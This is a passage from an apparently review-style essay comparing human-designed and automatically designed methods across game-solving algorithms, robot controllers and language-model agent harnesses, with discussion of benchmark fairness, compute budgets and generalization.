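A reader can find other oddities in the published code without running it. One line stops a weight from falling below 0.1, but the formula above it never gives less than 1, so the line has no effect. In the average, one factor gives more weight to rounds with large regrets and another gives them less. For a round whose largest regret is 1, the two together multiply the weight by about 0.6. A third term, in the exponent, raises that round's weight more than a hundredfold. A human author would probably have noticed that these terms counteract each other.

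Li and colleagues point out that the language model proposed the 500-round delay before averaging without being told that every run would last 1,000 rounds. But the system scored every candidate at round 1,000, so a delay that suited runs of that length had an advantage even if the model didn't know the length. A VAD-CFR run that ended at round 400 would not have begun to compute an average.

The convergence result for CFR doesn't automatically extend to a rewritten rule, so anyone relying on VAD-CFR in a new game needs a new proof or measurement. It is also unclear how much of VAD-CFR's lead comes from new mechanisms, because its sixteen numerical settings were all chosen for their results on four games. Li and colleagues compare finished algorithms, rather than tuning the human-made rules on those games with the same number of trials.

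### The search over population methods

In their second search, on PSRO, Li and colleagues let the language model rewrite two rules for weighting the pool of policies, one used during training and the other when measuring the result. SHOR-PSRO, the algorithm they found, blends a form of regret matching with a preference for the single policy currently doing best. The weight on this preference falls from 0.3 to 0.05 as the pool grows. SHOR-PSRO matched or beat the best earlier rule in eight of 11 games.

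Most of the algorithm's parts were dispensable. Of the nine changes that Li and colleagues tried, seven moved the overall score by less than 0.05, or roughly 12 per cent in exploitability. Removing regret matching had the largest effect, making exploitability about 33 times as high. They then wrote a minimal version of this algorithm too, called PM-PSRO.

| Stripped version | Compared with | Exploitability on training games | Exploitability on test games |
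|---|---|---|---|
| WOP-CFR | VAD-CFR | about 6.3 times | about 0.76 times |
| PM-PSRO | SHOR-PSRO | about 1.09 times | about 0.87 times |

The differences go in the same direction in both searches, though those for PM-PSRO are too small to be strong evidence. Li and colleagues also tested SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO on games with random payoffs, three to five players and up to 100 actions each, using 1,000 games for every setting. Both reached lower exploitability than all the established rules. These results are better evidence that the algorithms generalize than the card-game results are, because games with random payoffs do not resemble the training set.

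### When simple methods caught up

Researchers often compare a new algorithm with older, less carefully tuned ones. Two studies of learned policies show how much this can matter. Both studies cover only human-made algorithms, but the lesson also applies to machine-found ones.

By 2021 many researchers believed that teams of agents needed specialised learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general method that limits how far each update can change the policy, had a reputation for wasting data because it does not store old experience to train on again. Yu, Velu and colleagues tested whether teams needed specialised algorithms in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021). In their version of PPO, called MAPPO, each agent acts on what it can see, while a second network, used only during training, sees more of the game and estimates how well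 the team is doing. They reimplemented two rival methods, QMix and MADDPG, and searched over as many settings for each as for MAPPO.

The main test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from StarCraft II. MAPPO did at least as well as QMix on most of the 23 maps with the same amount of experience. On a map where 27 marines face 30, MAPPO won 94 per cent of games and QMix won 39 per cent. MAPPO also matched or beat RODE, a more elaborate method, on 10 of 14 maps, although the RODE figures came from published results rather than a new run. In simulated football drills MAPPO beat QMix by a wide margin, and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, it scored about the same as specialised methods.

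MAPPO won more than 95 per cent of its games on 18 of the StarCraft maps, which left little room to tell good methods apart. A version in which the second network saw no more than the agent itself did nearly as well on most maps, which is odd for a test of teamwork. *SMACv2* (2022) showed that a policy given only the number of the current time step, and no information about the battle, could still win games on many of the original maps. The battles varied so little that a team could succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. The revised benchmark generates new battles, so agents face situations they have not seen in training. Yu and colleagues' comparison still holds for the tasks they used, but it is weaker evidence about coordination than it appears from the win rates.

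The same question has since come up for competitive games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had looked weak in these games because researchers expected it to fail and so tuned it poorly. They compared PPO and two similar general methods with four more specialised ones, including the original PSRO and a method derived from CFR. They tested each algorithm with 50 random combinations of settings on each of five games, running each combination three times. They then ran the five best combinations ten more times each. The study took about 7,000 runs and 345,000 processor hours.

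None of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones. In a version of Liar's Dice with two dice per player, PPO averaged 0.49 a game against PSRO, where 1 would mean winning every time. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, that they tested only the original form of PSRO out of dozens, and that every run stopped at 10 million steps, when the algorithms were probably still improving. They published every tuning run because they had predicted the outcome.

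Their result is relevant to the PSRO search. Li and colleagues calculated each best reply exactly, to isolate the rule that weights the pool. In larger games a network has to learn the best reply, and plain PSRO did badly in those games. A better weighting rule might fix that, but the weighting rule might not be the cause. Li and colleagues leave deep reinforcement learning to future work.

### From small games to real ones

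The exact scores that make these comparisons convincing are available only for small games. The largest game in the study by Li and colleagues has 347,810 information sets, and the smallest has two. The games of Rudolph and colleagues have between 6 million and 27 million, and even these needed specially written code to calculate exploitability in about a minute. Rudolph and colleagues also argue that small games require a different skill, because an algorithm has to find nearly exact probabilities for a few recurring situations, whereas in a large game it has to act sensibly in a vast number of situations it never saw in training. VAD-CFR stores a separate total for every action in every information set, so it can't be used unchanged in games with too many information sets to list.

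Exploitability assumes known rules and payoffs, which competing pricing algorithms, for instance, don't have. It also considers only one player changing strategy at a time, so it gives little indication of how an agent would do with unfamiliar partners. Win rates on a fixed set of maps also give little indication of this.

Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that real-world use of multi-agent learning remains limited, which leaves few deployments to check any of this against. They also find that researchers often test their methods under fixed conditions that match the methods' assumptions. For example, many cooperative methods train a set team with access to the full state of the game, and they often perform poorly when the number of agents changes or when each agent can see less than it did in training.

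## Robots: engineered and learned control compared

Li and colleagues could score their algorithms exactly because a card game has complete rules. No set of equations fully describes a flying drone or a cluttered table, so robotics researchers have to compare controllers by running them on the same task and counting the successes. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared optimal control and reinforcement learning this way in drone racing. The experiment is three years old but still unusually informative, because it also tested why one approach did better.

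### Racing with and without a planned path

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as it can. Computing the fastest flight with a full model of the drone's physics takes hours, so engineers divide the work between a planner, which computes a route before the flight, and a controller, which follows that route in the air.

Song and colleagues tested two engineered designs. In trajectory tracking, the plan fixes where the drone should be at every moment. Model predictive control then follows the plan by choosing commands that minimise this cost:

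J = Σ (‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖ + ‖uₖ − ûₖ‖)

Here xₖ is the drone's predicted state after *k* steps, uₖ is the command at that step, and x̂ₖ and ûₖ are the planned values. Engineers choose how much weight each kind of error gets. In contouring control, the plan is a path without a timetable, and the controller is designed to move the drone as far along it as possible without straying.

The learned policy had no path. At every step of its training it received the reward

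r = ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ω‖

where *g* is the centre of the next gate, pₖ is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. A drone that moves from 5 metres to 4.8 metres from the gate earns 0.2, less a small penalty for spinning. A crash costs 10 and finishing earns 10.

All three controllers used the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them first on that model, with some of its physics varied at random, then on a more realistic simulated drone, and finally on a real one. In simulation, each controller started from 50 random positions. The table shows success rates and average lap times.

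| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

On the simple model, the learned policy was the slowest of the three and the only one that always succeeded. The fastest possible trajectory uses the motors' full power, so the drone has none left to correct course when it drifts. Trajectory tracking caused the real drone to crash immediately after launch.

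The zero in the last row makes engineered control look worse than it is. An earlier team had flown a similar tracker with its thrust limited to less than the motors could deliver, and it succeeded every time, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. An operator who needs reliability more than speed would be better off with that slow tracker than with a policy that fails 15 per cent of the time. A learned policy trained to keep a similar margin might do as well.

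### Why the learned policy won

Reinforcement learning might have performed better because it is a better optimiser or because it had a better objective. Song and colleagues first trained a policy to follow the planned trajectory, using the same objective as model predictive control. The policy followed the trajectory less accurately than model predictive control, and both did badly on the realistic model.

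Song and colleagues then trained policies with the same learning algorithm but different objectives, this time without random variation in the training physics, which can also make a policy more robust. The policy trained to follow the trajectory failed on the realistic model. The one trained to make progress through the gates flew through every gate, and closer to the centres. The researchers conclude that the learned policy did better than the engineered controllers because it could optimise the task itself, while the controllers had to optimise a substitute.

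The test did not include optimal control with the gate-progress reward, because standard optimal-control solvers cannot handle that reward, so how well this combination would perform is unknown. Contouring control, which keeps the path but drops the timetable, gives some indirect support for the diagnosis, because its success rate fell between those of the other two methods on the realistic model and the real drone.

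The planned path is also useful for oversight. Before a flight, an engineer can plot it and measure how close it comes to each gate. During the flight, a monitor can cut the motors if the drone drifts away from it. Song and colleagues say that control engineers favour separating planning from control largely because people can interpret what each part produces. The gate-progress policy outputs only the next command, so there is no path to check. A checker can run the policy in a simulator and study the flights, but these cover only the chosen starting points and the simulated physics.

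Training also produces a partial substitute for a planned path, a second network that estimates the future reward from any position. Song and colleagues plotted its estimates and found low values near the edges of the gates. The plot shows which positions the network rates as risky, but not where the drone will fly. The planned path, however, gave less assurance than it seemed to, because the time-optimal trajectory was sound in theory but the drone crashed at once when trying to follow it.

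### Racing since 2023

In 2022 a learned drone controller built by Song and colleagues beat three professional pilots, including two world champions, but it had near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system. Swift, another learned controller, beat champion pilots with only the sensors on its drone. According to Ilie and colleagues, Czechmanowski and colleagues' car-racing policy was the first to beat both expert human drivers and a leading form of model predictive control. Ilie and colleagues also describe a trend towards combining learning with physical equations for full-size cars.

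Ilie and colleagues applied racing skill to road safety. They trained a policy to race, then trained it further to bring a skidding car back under control quickly. In simulations starting from 294 states in which the car was already out of control, the policy recovered nearly three times as often as a Stanley controller, a simple rule that steers a car back towards a path. It also beat model predictive control and a policy trained only on recovery. The Stanley controller was a weak baseline. Since the policy could recover from 294 states at most, the Stanley controller must have failed from about two thirds of them or more.

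The study then compared the learned policy with the Stanley controller in 179 runs of a real one-tenth-scale car, from three starting states. The policy did better from all three, and from one of them it recovered half the time while the Stanley controller never did. Because the real-car runs compared the policy only with the Stanley controller, the evidence for its advantage over model predictive control comes from simulation. The whole study also assumes that the car's position and motion are already known.

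Ilie and colleagues' definition of recovery may be as useful to a checker as their policy. Earlier researchers had each used their own definition. One team counted a car as safe when it stopped, and another when it had slid at an angle of less than one degree for 100 time steps. Ilie and colleagues set limits on seven quantities, including steering angle, rate of turn and distance from the path. Anyone can apply this test to an engineered or a learned controller without knowing how the controller works.

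### How a vision-language-action model is trained and run

Handling objects is harder to describe in equations than flying a drone, because it involves contact, friction and soft materials. Vision-language-action models therefore learn from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the robot's position and the commands.

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, give a typical format. The network receives two images, eight numbers that describe the gripper's position and orientation, and an instruction in words. It returns seven numbers, three for movement, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. In its simplest form, training reduces the average squared difference between what the policy π does in each recorded situation sₜ and what the demonstrator did, aₜ:

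L = (1/*T*) Σ ‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Developers usually train on many tasks first and then fine-tune the network on a smaller set of demonstrations for the job in hand.

The network predicts a short series of movements, and the robot carries out only part of it before the network observes the scene again and predicts a new series. A model from the Toyota Research Institute, for example, predicts 16 steps, of which the robot carries out eight. At ten steps a second, the robot acts for 0.8 seconds on each observation. Model predictive control also replans before finishing each series, but it uses a physical model and a written objective that a checker can read, whereas the network's only standard for a good movement is what the demonstrators did.

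The Toyota team tested whether training on many tasks helps in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. In the real-world trials, the policies ran in random order, and the operator did not know which one was controlling the robot. The operator matched the scene to an image on a screen so that each policy started from the same arrangement. Each policy attempted each task 50 times under each set of conditions.

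Over all tasks together, the pretrained and fine-tuned models did better than the single-task policies. In simulation the difference was clear on only three of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, but on ten of 16 when the team changed the conditions from those in training. For setting a breakfast table, a new task, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15 per cent of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model never clearly beat the single-task policies in the real world, and was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons. (The team discovered afterwards that they had made an error in scaling the pretraining data, which may have held it back.)

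Strangely, the fine-tuned robot stayed where it was until time ran out in 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, but it did not do this under the changed conditions.

All the policies in the study were learned, so it says nothing about engineered controllers.

### Adding an explicit plan

Many researchers now combine an explicit planner like Shakey's with learned policies that carry out the movements. They often write the planner's action rules in PDDL, a standard language.

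Duggan and colleagues compared such a hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model, on a simulated Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The robot had to move a stack of blocks, one at a time, from one area to another without putting a larger block on a smaller one. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts and π0 in 34 per cent. With four blocks, which neither had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded in 78 per cent and π0 in none. Fine-tuning π0 took 40 hours and used about 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid.

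Most of the difference on the three-block puzzle seems to come from how reliably each robot picked up and placed a block, rather than from planning. The puzzle takes seven moves. If moves fail independently, which is only roughly true, π0's 87 per cent success rate on single moves predicts that it would finish 38 per cent of puzzles (0.87⁷), and it actually finished 34 per cent. The hybrid's 99 per cent success rate on single moves predicts 93 per cent. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movement. When they gave another copy of π0 a correct plan one step at a time, it did not finish any puzzles.

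π0 failed the four-block puzzle for a different reason: it kept trying to make the opening move of the three-block puzzle. At 87 per cent success per move, it would still have completed all fifteen moves about 12 per cent of the time, but it never did. The copy that received correct instructions did the same, which shows that a plan helps only if the policy carrying it out follows it.

The hybrid inferred its planning rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking, using labels that people supplied. A Python script with ready-made grasping and placing routines produced the demonstrations for both systems, including complete solutions of the puzzle for π0. This script was therefore a hand-designed controller for the task, but the comparison did not include it. The script may have had access to the exact position of every block, whereas the robots trained on its demonstrations had to work from images.

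*Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) shows that a robot can also plan without PDDL. A real robot arm used a learned model of what its actions do to join short transitions from its training data into a longer plan, and reached 100 per cent task progress on a four-disk Hanoi puzzle. Explicit planning still seems to matter in this system, but people did not have to define the symbols.

#### Plans that a model writes

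In *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026), a model that handles images and text writes the PDDL from one demonstration, a short description and the names of the available actions. Software then checks the syntax and looks for a plan, the model compares its PDDL with the demonstration, and a simulated robot tries the plan. Any error goes back to the model for correction.

An oil-change task shows why the checks are necessary. The engine's cap is on at the start and has to be on at the end, so if the goal is only "cap fastened", a robot can meet it by doing nothing. The planner then returns an empty plan, which reveals the mistake, and the model has to add a condition such as "the cap has been open once".

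On six simulated tasks with ten trials each, PDDL-ART produced a correct plan 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent when the same model reasoned in words and wrote the list of actions directly. The difference is nine trials out of 60, eight of them from the tasks of changing an oil filter and changing the oil. Without the corrections, the PDDL version got only 55 per cent. The model that wrote actions directly had no such corrections, so the budgets were not matched, and some of PDDL-ART's gain may come from feedback rather than from PDDL. The effects of feedback and PDDL are hard to separate completely, because a parser and a planner can automatically check a PDDL file but not a bare list of actions.

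#### Tracking the steps of a plan

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds less structure. A handwritten grammar turns an instruction such as "put the bowl in the drawer and close it" into the steps pick, place and close, and the system gives the vision-language-action model the current step. A trained classifier and a handwritten rule must agree before the system moves to the next step. For example, the system counts a pick as complete only if the gripper has received the command to close and its fingers are still apart, which means they are holding something. On a real arm, with 100 trials for each system, success rose from 40 to 60 per cent.

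The plan probably explains only part of this gain. The gain was 20 points on every type of task, including tasks where the robot only had to pick something up. Zhu and colleagues prove that with a one-step plan their system runs exactly like the underlying model, so the gain on those tasks must come from differences in training or from chance. In simulation, removing the plan tracking lowered success on long tasks from 40.6 to 38.0 per cent, while removing a stage of practice lowered it to 28.2. Chance could also have a large effect. Over three training runs in simulation, the plain model averaged 29.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 25.6 points, so the result depends heavily on which trained copy the researchers test.

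The gripper rule raised success by only 1.6 points, but it made the log much more useful to a checker. With the rule, 68.2 per cent of the system's moves to a new step soon matched real progress in the simulator, compared with 23.2 per cent without it. Someone investigating a failure therefore has much better evidence of which step the robot had reached.

### Which tasks favour which design

Learned control has the clearest advantage when movement is fast, the physics is uncertain and a simulator can score the result, as in racing. Learning from demonstrations suits soft, transparent or reflective objects, which are easy for people to handle but hard for them to model. Engineered control is still attractive when the physics is well understood and operators can accept a lower speed in exchange for a path they can inspect.

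Explicit plans are most useful when steps have a strict order or the task is longer than any in training. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies explicit plans to handling surgical instruments, where the robot has to remember which steps it has finished and choose between branches.

The largest gains from planning appear where researchers leave out motor control. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose household actions, such as opening a fridge, but block any action whose written preconditions do not hold. A search then compares the remaining options. Using a model with 4 billion parameters, this system beat a 27-billion-parameter model that acted directly from images by 32 percentage points in one simulated household and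 63 in another. Most of the remaining failures came from perception. For example, the robot cannot carry out a valid plan to fetch an apple it has not noticed. A checker can confirm the order of the steps before such a robot moves, but must test separately whether the robot sees and grips correctly.

The researchers who ran these comparisons had usually built one of the methods themselves. The Hanoi study has four authors, three of whom had helped develop its hybrid in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025). The team fine-tuned π0 with its default settings, which included a conversion step meant for a different kind of data, but they report that switching that step off did not change the overall pattern. Kamale and Berenson, Zhu and colleagues, and Albinhassan and colleagues also tested their own systems. The drone comparison is somewhat safer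 from this bias, because Romero, who had led the work on contouring control, also co-wrote the study that found it inferior. The Toyota team's blinded trials stop an operator from favouring one policy during a test, but they can't show whether the researchers tuned one method more carefully beforehand.

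## Language-model agents: human-written and automatically designed harnesses compared

A harness is easier to test than a robot, because a computer can run the same language model under two harnesses on hundreds of tasks and count the successes. Making the comparison fair is harder, because a harness can score higher just by calling the model more often, and a search over harnesses makes many calls before anyone uses the result. The best-known early comparison did not hold the number of calls equal, and researchers who later did so got much less impressive results from automatic design.

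### Meta Agent Search

Meta Agent Search (Hu et al., 2024) keeps an archive of agents, each stored as code with its score. People start the archive with known designs, such as chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and debate, in which several copies of the model argue over the answer.

The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. It reviews its draft twice to check that the idea is new. The system then runs the agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta-agent receives the error and can try up to five times to fix it. The system adds the agent and its score to the archive, even if the score is low, and the next round begins. Hu and colleagues ran 25 or 30 rounds for each kind of task.

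GPT-4 wrote the designs, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 carried them out. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, GPT-4's best design scored 79.4 on F1, a measure of how closely an answer's words match the correct answer. That was 13.6 points more than the best human design (65.8). On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, GPT-4's best design solved 53.4 per cent, 14.4 points more than the best human design (39.0). The gains on general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA) were only 3.7 and 3.0 points, and each of those scores had a margin of error of about 3 points.

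Both models are now old. Hu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 already had enough knowledge for the reading and mathematics questions and lost points mainly through slips, which a good workflow can catch. They expected the gains on science to grow as models became more knowledgeable. But a workflow helps less when a model makes fewer slips, and later results suggest that this effect matters more.

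Hu and colleagues also claim that their agents keep their advantage on new tasks and with new models. The evidence is good for similar tasks: agents found on MGSM beat the human designs on two other sets of mathematics problems by 25.9 and 13.2 points. The evidence is more mixed for other subjects and new models. On general knowledge, two of the three mathematics agents scored below the best human design. On ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, the researchers moved three agents from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet. One scored 48.3 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent for Self-Refine, the best human design, but the other two only matched Self-Refine.

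Some of the advantage may also come from extra model calls. In the third round on ARC, the meta-agent wrote a design that produces several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs kept this pattern. Calling a model many times usually costs more than calling it once, whether a person or a meta-agent wrote the workflow.

### Does the archive help?

The archive is supposed to let the meta-agent learn from its earlier attempts. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* by changing which designs the meta-agent could see. They chose the agent that scored highest on the training questions and then scored it on separate test questions.

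| What the meta-agent saw | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (best starting design) | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| All earlier designs | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

Searching helped, but the meta-agent did worse when shown all its earlier designs, as in Hu and colleagues' method, than when shown none. Nearly three-quarters of that difference comes from the mathematics problems, and each figure is an average of only three runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. El and colleagues favour showing the seven best designs, which gave the highest training scores but did no better on average on the test questions than showing none. Much of the benefit of Meta Agent Search may therefore come from writing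 many designs and keeping the best one, with little learning from one round to the next.

### When a design pays for itself

The search for a new agent design costs money before the agent answers any questions. El and colleagues therefore asked how many questions the agent must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the search, falls below that of the starting design.

Suppose the old agent costs c₀ per use and is right with probability p₀. Each correct answer then costs c₀ / p₀ on average. The new agent costs c₁ per use and is right with probability p₁, and the search that found it cost *C*. After *n* uses, its cost per correct answer is (*C* + *n*c₁) / (*n*p₁). The two are equal when

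*n* = *C* / (p₁c₀ / p₀ − c₁)

In a hypothetical case, the search costs $30, accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.72, and both agents cost $0.010 per use. The term p₁c₀ / p₀ is then $0.012, so the new agent saves $0.002 per use and the search pays for itself after 15,000 uses. If the new agent costs $0.012 per use, it saves nothing and the search never pays for itself. In general, the search can pay for itself only if accuracy rises by a larger proportion than the cost per use.

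The agents that El and colleagues' meta-agent designed cost more to run, on average, than the starting designs. Only the search that ignored earlier designs broke even, and it did so on DROP and MMLU after about 15,000 questions. It never broke even on MGSM, even though accuracy rose by about a third, so the cost per question must have risen at least as much.

This calculation treats a wrong answer as useless but harmless. El and colleagues accept that it best suits tasks where somebody can easily check the answers. If each wrong answer instead costs an amount *L* to put right, the new agent saves c₀ − c₁ + (p₁ − p₀)*L* per use. With *L* at $1, the $0.012 agent, which could never pay for itself under the original calculation, saves $0.118 per use and recovers the $30 spent on the search after about 254 uses. The cost of correcting mistakes can therefore matter more than the price of the model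 in deciding whether automatic design is worth the money.

The uses also have to happen before the design goes out of date, because a harness that suits one model may not suit its successor. The company may then have to pay for another search.

### Spending the same budget on more attempts

By 2026, researchers were searching over whole harnesses and reporting higher scores on difficult programming tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) objected that nobody had compared these searches with simply letting the agent try again, and that researchers often tested the results on the same tasks they had used for the search.

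They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. Every method started from the same harness, which gave the model one tool for running commands, and could run the agent five times per task. This budget did not count the meta-agent's own calls while it edited a harness, which if anything favours the searches.

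Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, giving the agent a summary of the previous attempt each time. Harness evolution runs the agent on all the tasks, has a meta-agent revise the shared harness, and repeats. For this, Wang and colleagues used an existing method, AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), but switched off the part that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere. Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task, so it produces nothing reusable for the next task.

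Each task has a program that tests whether the agent succeeded. Wang and colleagues first hid the test results from every method, so the agent had to judge its own work, then repeated the experiment with the results visible. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | Tests hidden: tasks solved by the final answer | Tests visible: tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
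| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

With the tests hidden, evolving the harness gave slightly worse results than leaving it unchanged. The largest drop was GPT-5.4's, from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent. The meta-agent had only the model's own evaluation of each attempt to work from, and it may have corrected things that were not wrong.

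Every method solved more tasks when the tests were visible, mostly because it had five attempts. On a single attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7 per cent of tasks, only about two points more than the starting harness. Wang and colleagues list 82.0 per cent for parallel sampling beside that figure, but parallel sampling used the tests to choose the best of five attempts. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, with a gap of three points.

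A good objection to this comparison is that parallel sampling means paying for five attempts on every future task, whereas a company pays for an evolved harness once and can then use it for years. If the improvement carried over to new tasks, the search could be better value even though it did worse on these 89.

Wang and colleagues searched for harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best one on another 10 and measured it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after the search. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one stayed the same. With only 34 test tasks, each task is worth about three points, so the result doesn't rule out a modest improvement. The search was also short, since a budget of five allowed only four revisions of the starting harness.

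Terminal-Bench may be a poor benchmark for finding better harnesses. Wang and colleagues point out that a single command-line tool is enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. The remaining failures may come from the model, in which case rewriting the harness won't help much.

### Teams of agents at equal cost

People also design harnesses that run several copies of a model as a team. These teams often beat a single agent, but they make more model calls. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave both the same number of model calls during the search, rather than the same number of attempts.

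In Dylan and colleagues' agent team, a planner sets sub-goals, an executor chooses actions, and a critic comments when the executor gets stuck. All three use the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers first ran an automatic search to improve the instructions for the executor working alone, and counted the model calls the search made. A second search, for all three roles, had to stop at the same number of calls. They then tested the results on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulator that describes rooms and objects in words.

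The single agent solved 88 tasks with no added instructions and 101 with the evolved ones. The team solved 103. The two-task difference is well within chance (p = 0.80), and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. By the break-even formula, the team would never pay for itself, because it raised success by 2 per cent and cost by 79 per cent. The search ended with no added instructions for the planner or critic. Dylan and colleagues also tried a more generous budget that did not count the team's extra calls during the search, but the team only tied with the single agent.

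But automatic design did improve the single agent in the same experiment. Evolved instructions, such as opening a closed cupboard before taking something out, raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points without increasing the number of calls per task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the search made almost no difference, and the team scored lower than the single agent, though that could also be chance.

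The result applies to one team that used the same small model in every role, so the planner had no knowledge that the executor lacked. A stronger model as planner might help, and 134 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit even from the team tested.

### Long games

Wang and colleagues found much better results for automatic design in long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with a person. Wang and colleagues used 25 public games, allowed 2,000 actions, and compared sequential refinement under a fixed harness with harness scaling, in which the agent can rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it plays.

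The average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Both are relative gains of about 80 per cent. Memory alone accounted for 16 of the 34 points with Opus, and the rest came from skills and tools that the agent wrote for itself. One of those tools compares two successive screens to show what changed. The gains were uneven, and Opus's score on one game fell from 18.5 to 3.6.

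The gains were smaller on five games from EdgeBench, which include exploring a dungeon and running a transport company for up to 12 hours. Scores rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an average relative gain of about 11 per cent.

These games give the agent a score or another sign of progress after almost every action, so it can quickly see whether a new tool helps. These models also still have room to improve on the games. Wang and colleagues mention that a similar harness with the newer Opus 5 reportedly gets a perfect score on all 25 public games, so a search couldn't raise its score there. In both sets of games, each harness was specific to one game. The results support letting an agent adapt during a long task, but they don't show that it ends up with a harness that is better in general.

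### Do evolved harnesses work on new tasks?

Wang and colleagues found no gains on new tasks, but Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did in *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses*. They used three benchmarks, two for programming and one for assistants that handle changing situations. They kept the test tasks separate from those used in the search, and started from Codex and Claude Code, two harnesses that professional developers had already refined.

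Meta-Harness, whose meta-agent can read the code, scores and logs of all earlier candidates, improved on the starting harness in all six combinations of benchmark and harness, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. AHE, the method that had failed for Wang and colleagues, gained 3.0 to 7.7 points. Liu and colleagues ran it with its original procedure, which may have included the search for outside harnesses that Wang and colleagues switched off. Liu and colleagues did not compare the methods with parallel sampling, so spending the same money on extra attempts might have improved scores as much.

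Their results also show that a search can do worse with more training tasks. On one programming benchmark, AHE fell from 63.0 per cent with 80 tasks to 57.7 with 200, the same score as the starting harness. Liu and colleagues think the meta-agent loses track of what matters when it reads too many overlapping failure reports. Their own method, Successive Scale Racing, ranks the reports by how useful and varied they are, then writes four candidate harnesses, one each from the top quarter, the top half, the top three-quarters and all of the reports. It tests the candidates on the same small batches of tasks, drops the weakest along the way, and keeps the old harness unless a candidate beats it. Its score kept rising with more training tasks, from 64.3 per cent with 40 to 68.3 with 200.

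#### New tasks of the same kind and of a different kind

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, help explain why the evidence is mixed. They ran several searches on 120 legal tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8, then tested each harness on 40 unseen legal tasks and three other benchmarks of office and professional work.

| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | Unseen legal tasks | Average on three other benchmarks |
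|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method helped with unseen legal tasks. On the other benchmarks, Meta-Harness kept only 0.9 points of its gain, and AHE did slightly worse than the starting harness. These two searches had overfitted to legal work in general rather than to particular tasks, which may not matter to a law firm that only wants help with legal work. Xia, Han and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, which is usually a reason for caution, but Meta-Harness's first author, Yoonho Lee, is among those colleagues.

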